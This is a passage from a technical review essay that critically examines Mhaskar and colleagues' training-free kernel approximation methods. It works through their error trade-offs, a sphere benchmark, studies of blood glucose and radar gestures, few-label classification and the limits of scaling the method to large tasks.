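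The condition on M in the theorem is what makes the second term as small as the first. For q = 2, s = 1 and 10,000 examples, again with constants set to 1, the terms are:

| Degree n | Approximation term | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The best degree is about 10. A surface of dimension q supports about n^q independent polynomials of degree n, which is about 100 for n = 10 and q = 2. The classical sizing rule also gives N = 100 for 10,000 examples with d = 2 and s = 1. The proposal uses a formula instead of a search for weights, but it still balances approximation error against sampling error.

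Mhaskar and O'Dowd saw the effect of the second term when they used 8,192 noise-free signals and q = 2. Raising n generally reduced the error, but the maximum error was higher at n = 128 than at n = 64, which they attribute to overfitting. At n = 128, n^q is 16,384, twice the number of examples. In this respect, their method follows the traditional trade-off more closely than deep networks do.

### A benchmark on the sphere

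The most impressive numbers come from a different version of the method. Mhaskar and colleagues approximated a known function on an ordinary sphere from its exact values at 65,536 random points. The function is a smooth exponential plus a tiny bump with a kinked edge, covering about 0.4% of the surface. Each method used polynomials of degree below 64, which have 4,096 coefficients. The table gives the share of 20,000 test points where the error was below each threshold:

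| Method | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 99.11% | 86.10% | 0.92% |
| Quadrature weights, sharp cut-off | 99.19% | 84.99% | 0.74% |
| Quadrature weights, localised kernel | 99.18% | 97.19% | 90.78% |

Localisation works, since the kink no longer spoils the approximation on the rest of the sphere. But the method tested here, unlike the one in the theorem, requires a known surface and quadrature weights, which come from solving a large system of equations. Its advantage also appears only at very high precision. Label noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 would add a typical error of more than 0.000001 to the predictions, enough to eliminate that advantage in the last column.

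Mhaskar and colleagues also report 3.19% in the last column for the localised kernel with what they call a straightforward Monte Carlo method. If this means equal weights, as in the theorem, the figure is hard to believe. With 65,536 random points and this degree, an equal-weight average should have a typical error of at least about an eighth of the function's value, yet the reported errors are below 0.01 at every test point. The Monte Carlo results with a sharp cut-off match those of least squares in every digit, which also suggests the weights were not equal.

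### Blood glucose and hand gestures

The review cites studies of blood glucose and hand gestures as evidence on real data. It states that the direct approach outperformed the deep networks typically used in both, which is a stronger claim than the studies make.

Mhaskar, Pereverzyev and van der Walt (2021), in *A function approximation approach to the prediction of blood glucose levels*, used a similar kernel to predict glucose 30, 60 or 90 minutes ahead from seven recent readings. They had two datasets, D and J, with 25 young diabetic patients in each. They built the model from half the patients, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a small network from MATLAB's standard toolbox. Their score counts a prediction as accurate if it is clinically adequate for both the level and its rate of change:

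| Dataset and horizon | Glucose range | Kernel method | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, 30 minutes | Low | 85.05% | 0.24% |
| D, 30 minutes | Normal | 84.96% | 83.42% |
| D, 30 minutes | High | 64.18% | 47.00% |
| J, 60 minutes | Low | 84.27% | 0.06% |
| J, 60 minutes | Normal | 75.43% | 81.12% |
| J, 60 minutes | High | 63.13% | 59.83% |

The network failed in the low range. Low readings made up only 13.5% of an average patient's data in D and 4.3% in J, so a network could do badly on them and still have a fairly low average loss.

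But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the kernel. The kernel method used a separate estimator for each range, with its own degree, while a single network covered all three. The low-range estimator learned only from examples in which the later level was low, and the researchers applied it to patients whose current reading was low, so it was biased towards predicting low levels. Three separate networks, or a loss that gave more weight to low readings, would have made the test fairer. The design also has a clinical weakness, because a patient whose glucose is normal now but about to fall goes to the normal-range estimator, which was trained on no examples that ended low and is unlikely to give a warning.

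*A Manifold Learning Approach for Gesture Recognition from Micro-Doppler Radar Measurements* (Mason, Mhaskar and Guo, 2021) makes a still weaker claim. The abstract describes the accuracy as "near-competitive" with deep networks, and according to the text, the kernel methods sometimes beat the networks and sometimes do not. Their consistent advantage was faster training.

Mason and colleagues explain that radar studies have too little data for the direct formula to work well, so they put their kernels into support vector machines, which are classifiers trained by minimising a loss. Their work therefore doesn't test building an approximation without optimisation either. In one set of experiments, higher settings of the kernel overfitted, so they had to use the lowest setting, at which the kernel reduces to a Gaussian bell curve.

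### Classifying with very few labels

The proposal treats classification separately because the target jumps from one class to another, which makes smoothness a poor assumption. In *A signal separation view of classification*, Mhaskar and O'Dowd (2025) use localised kernels, which can separate sources that are close together in signal processing. The method first ignores the labels and uses a kernel to map the regions where inputs occur. If gaps separate the classes, each region belongs to one class, and requesting one label per region is enough to classify every input.

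In an artificial example with three separate crescents, three labels gave 100% accuracy. In a harder example, where a noisy circle and a noisy ellipse crossed, 35 labels for 2,000 points gave 83% accuracy, with most of the mistakes near the crossings.

This could save a great deal of labelling, but it still needs enough examples to detect the gaps. To detect a gap of width η, the kernel's degree must be at least about 1/η, and the number of unlabelled examples must be at least about that degree raised to the power of the data's dimension. For ten-dimensional data and a gap of 0.1, that is about 10 billion examples, with constants set to 1. Sample size therefore limits resolution here too. The theory also proves that suitable clusters exist but gives no provably reliable way to find them, which Mhaskar and colleagues list as an open problem.

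### Large image and language tasks

The tests in these papers are all small by current standards. Besides the glucose and gesture data, they use artificial curves, simulated physical signals, a collection of documents, and the Salinas and Indian Pines images, in which the task is to classify each pixel from its spectrum. *Learning Without Training* (2026) tests the classification method on the same kinds of data. None of the papers reports a result on a large image benchmark or a language-modelling task. Mhaskar and colleagues point out that the attention step in transformers, which combines information from different tokens, resembles a kernel-weighted sum, but they offer this as a suggestion for theory and report no experiment on it.

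The theorem gives little reason to expect success at that scale. If the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 lay on a ten-dimensional surface, the target had s = 1 and the constants were 1, the guaranteed error would be about 0.4 for labels of 0 or 1. The method might do better than its guarantee, as networks do, but this would need to be shown.

A more basic difficulty is that q counts every dimension along which the data vary, including those that don't affect the label. Suppose the inputs vary in ten ways but the label depends on only two of them. The kernel treats all ten alike and needs about 10¹² examples for an error of 0.1, whereas with the two relevant features alone it would need about 10,000. A network may be able to find those features during training, but the direct method has no step for finding them. Mhaskar and O'Dowd expect it to work best when the modeller already has the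 right features.

Mhaskar and colleagues call finding the right features, with guarantees, an important open question. They regard the usual answer, that deep networks find these features automatically, as "a vicious circle" because its proponents explain deep learning's success by saying the networks detect the right features, then cite that success as evidence that they do.
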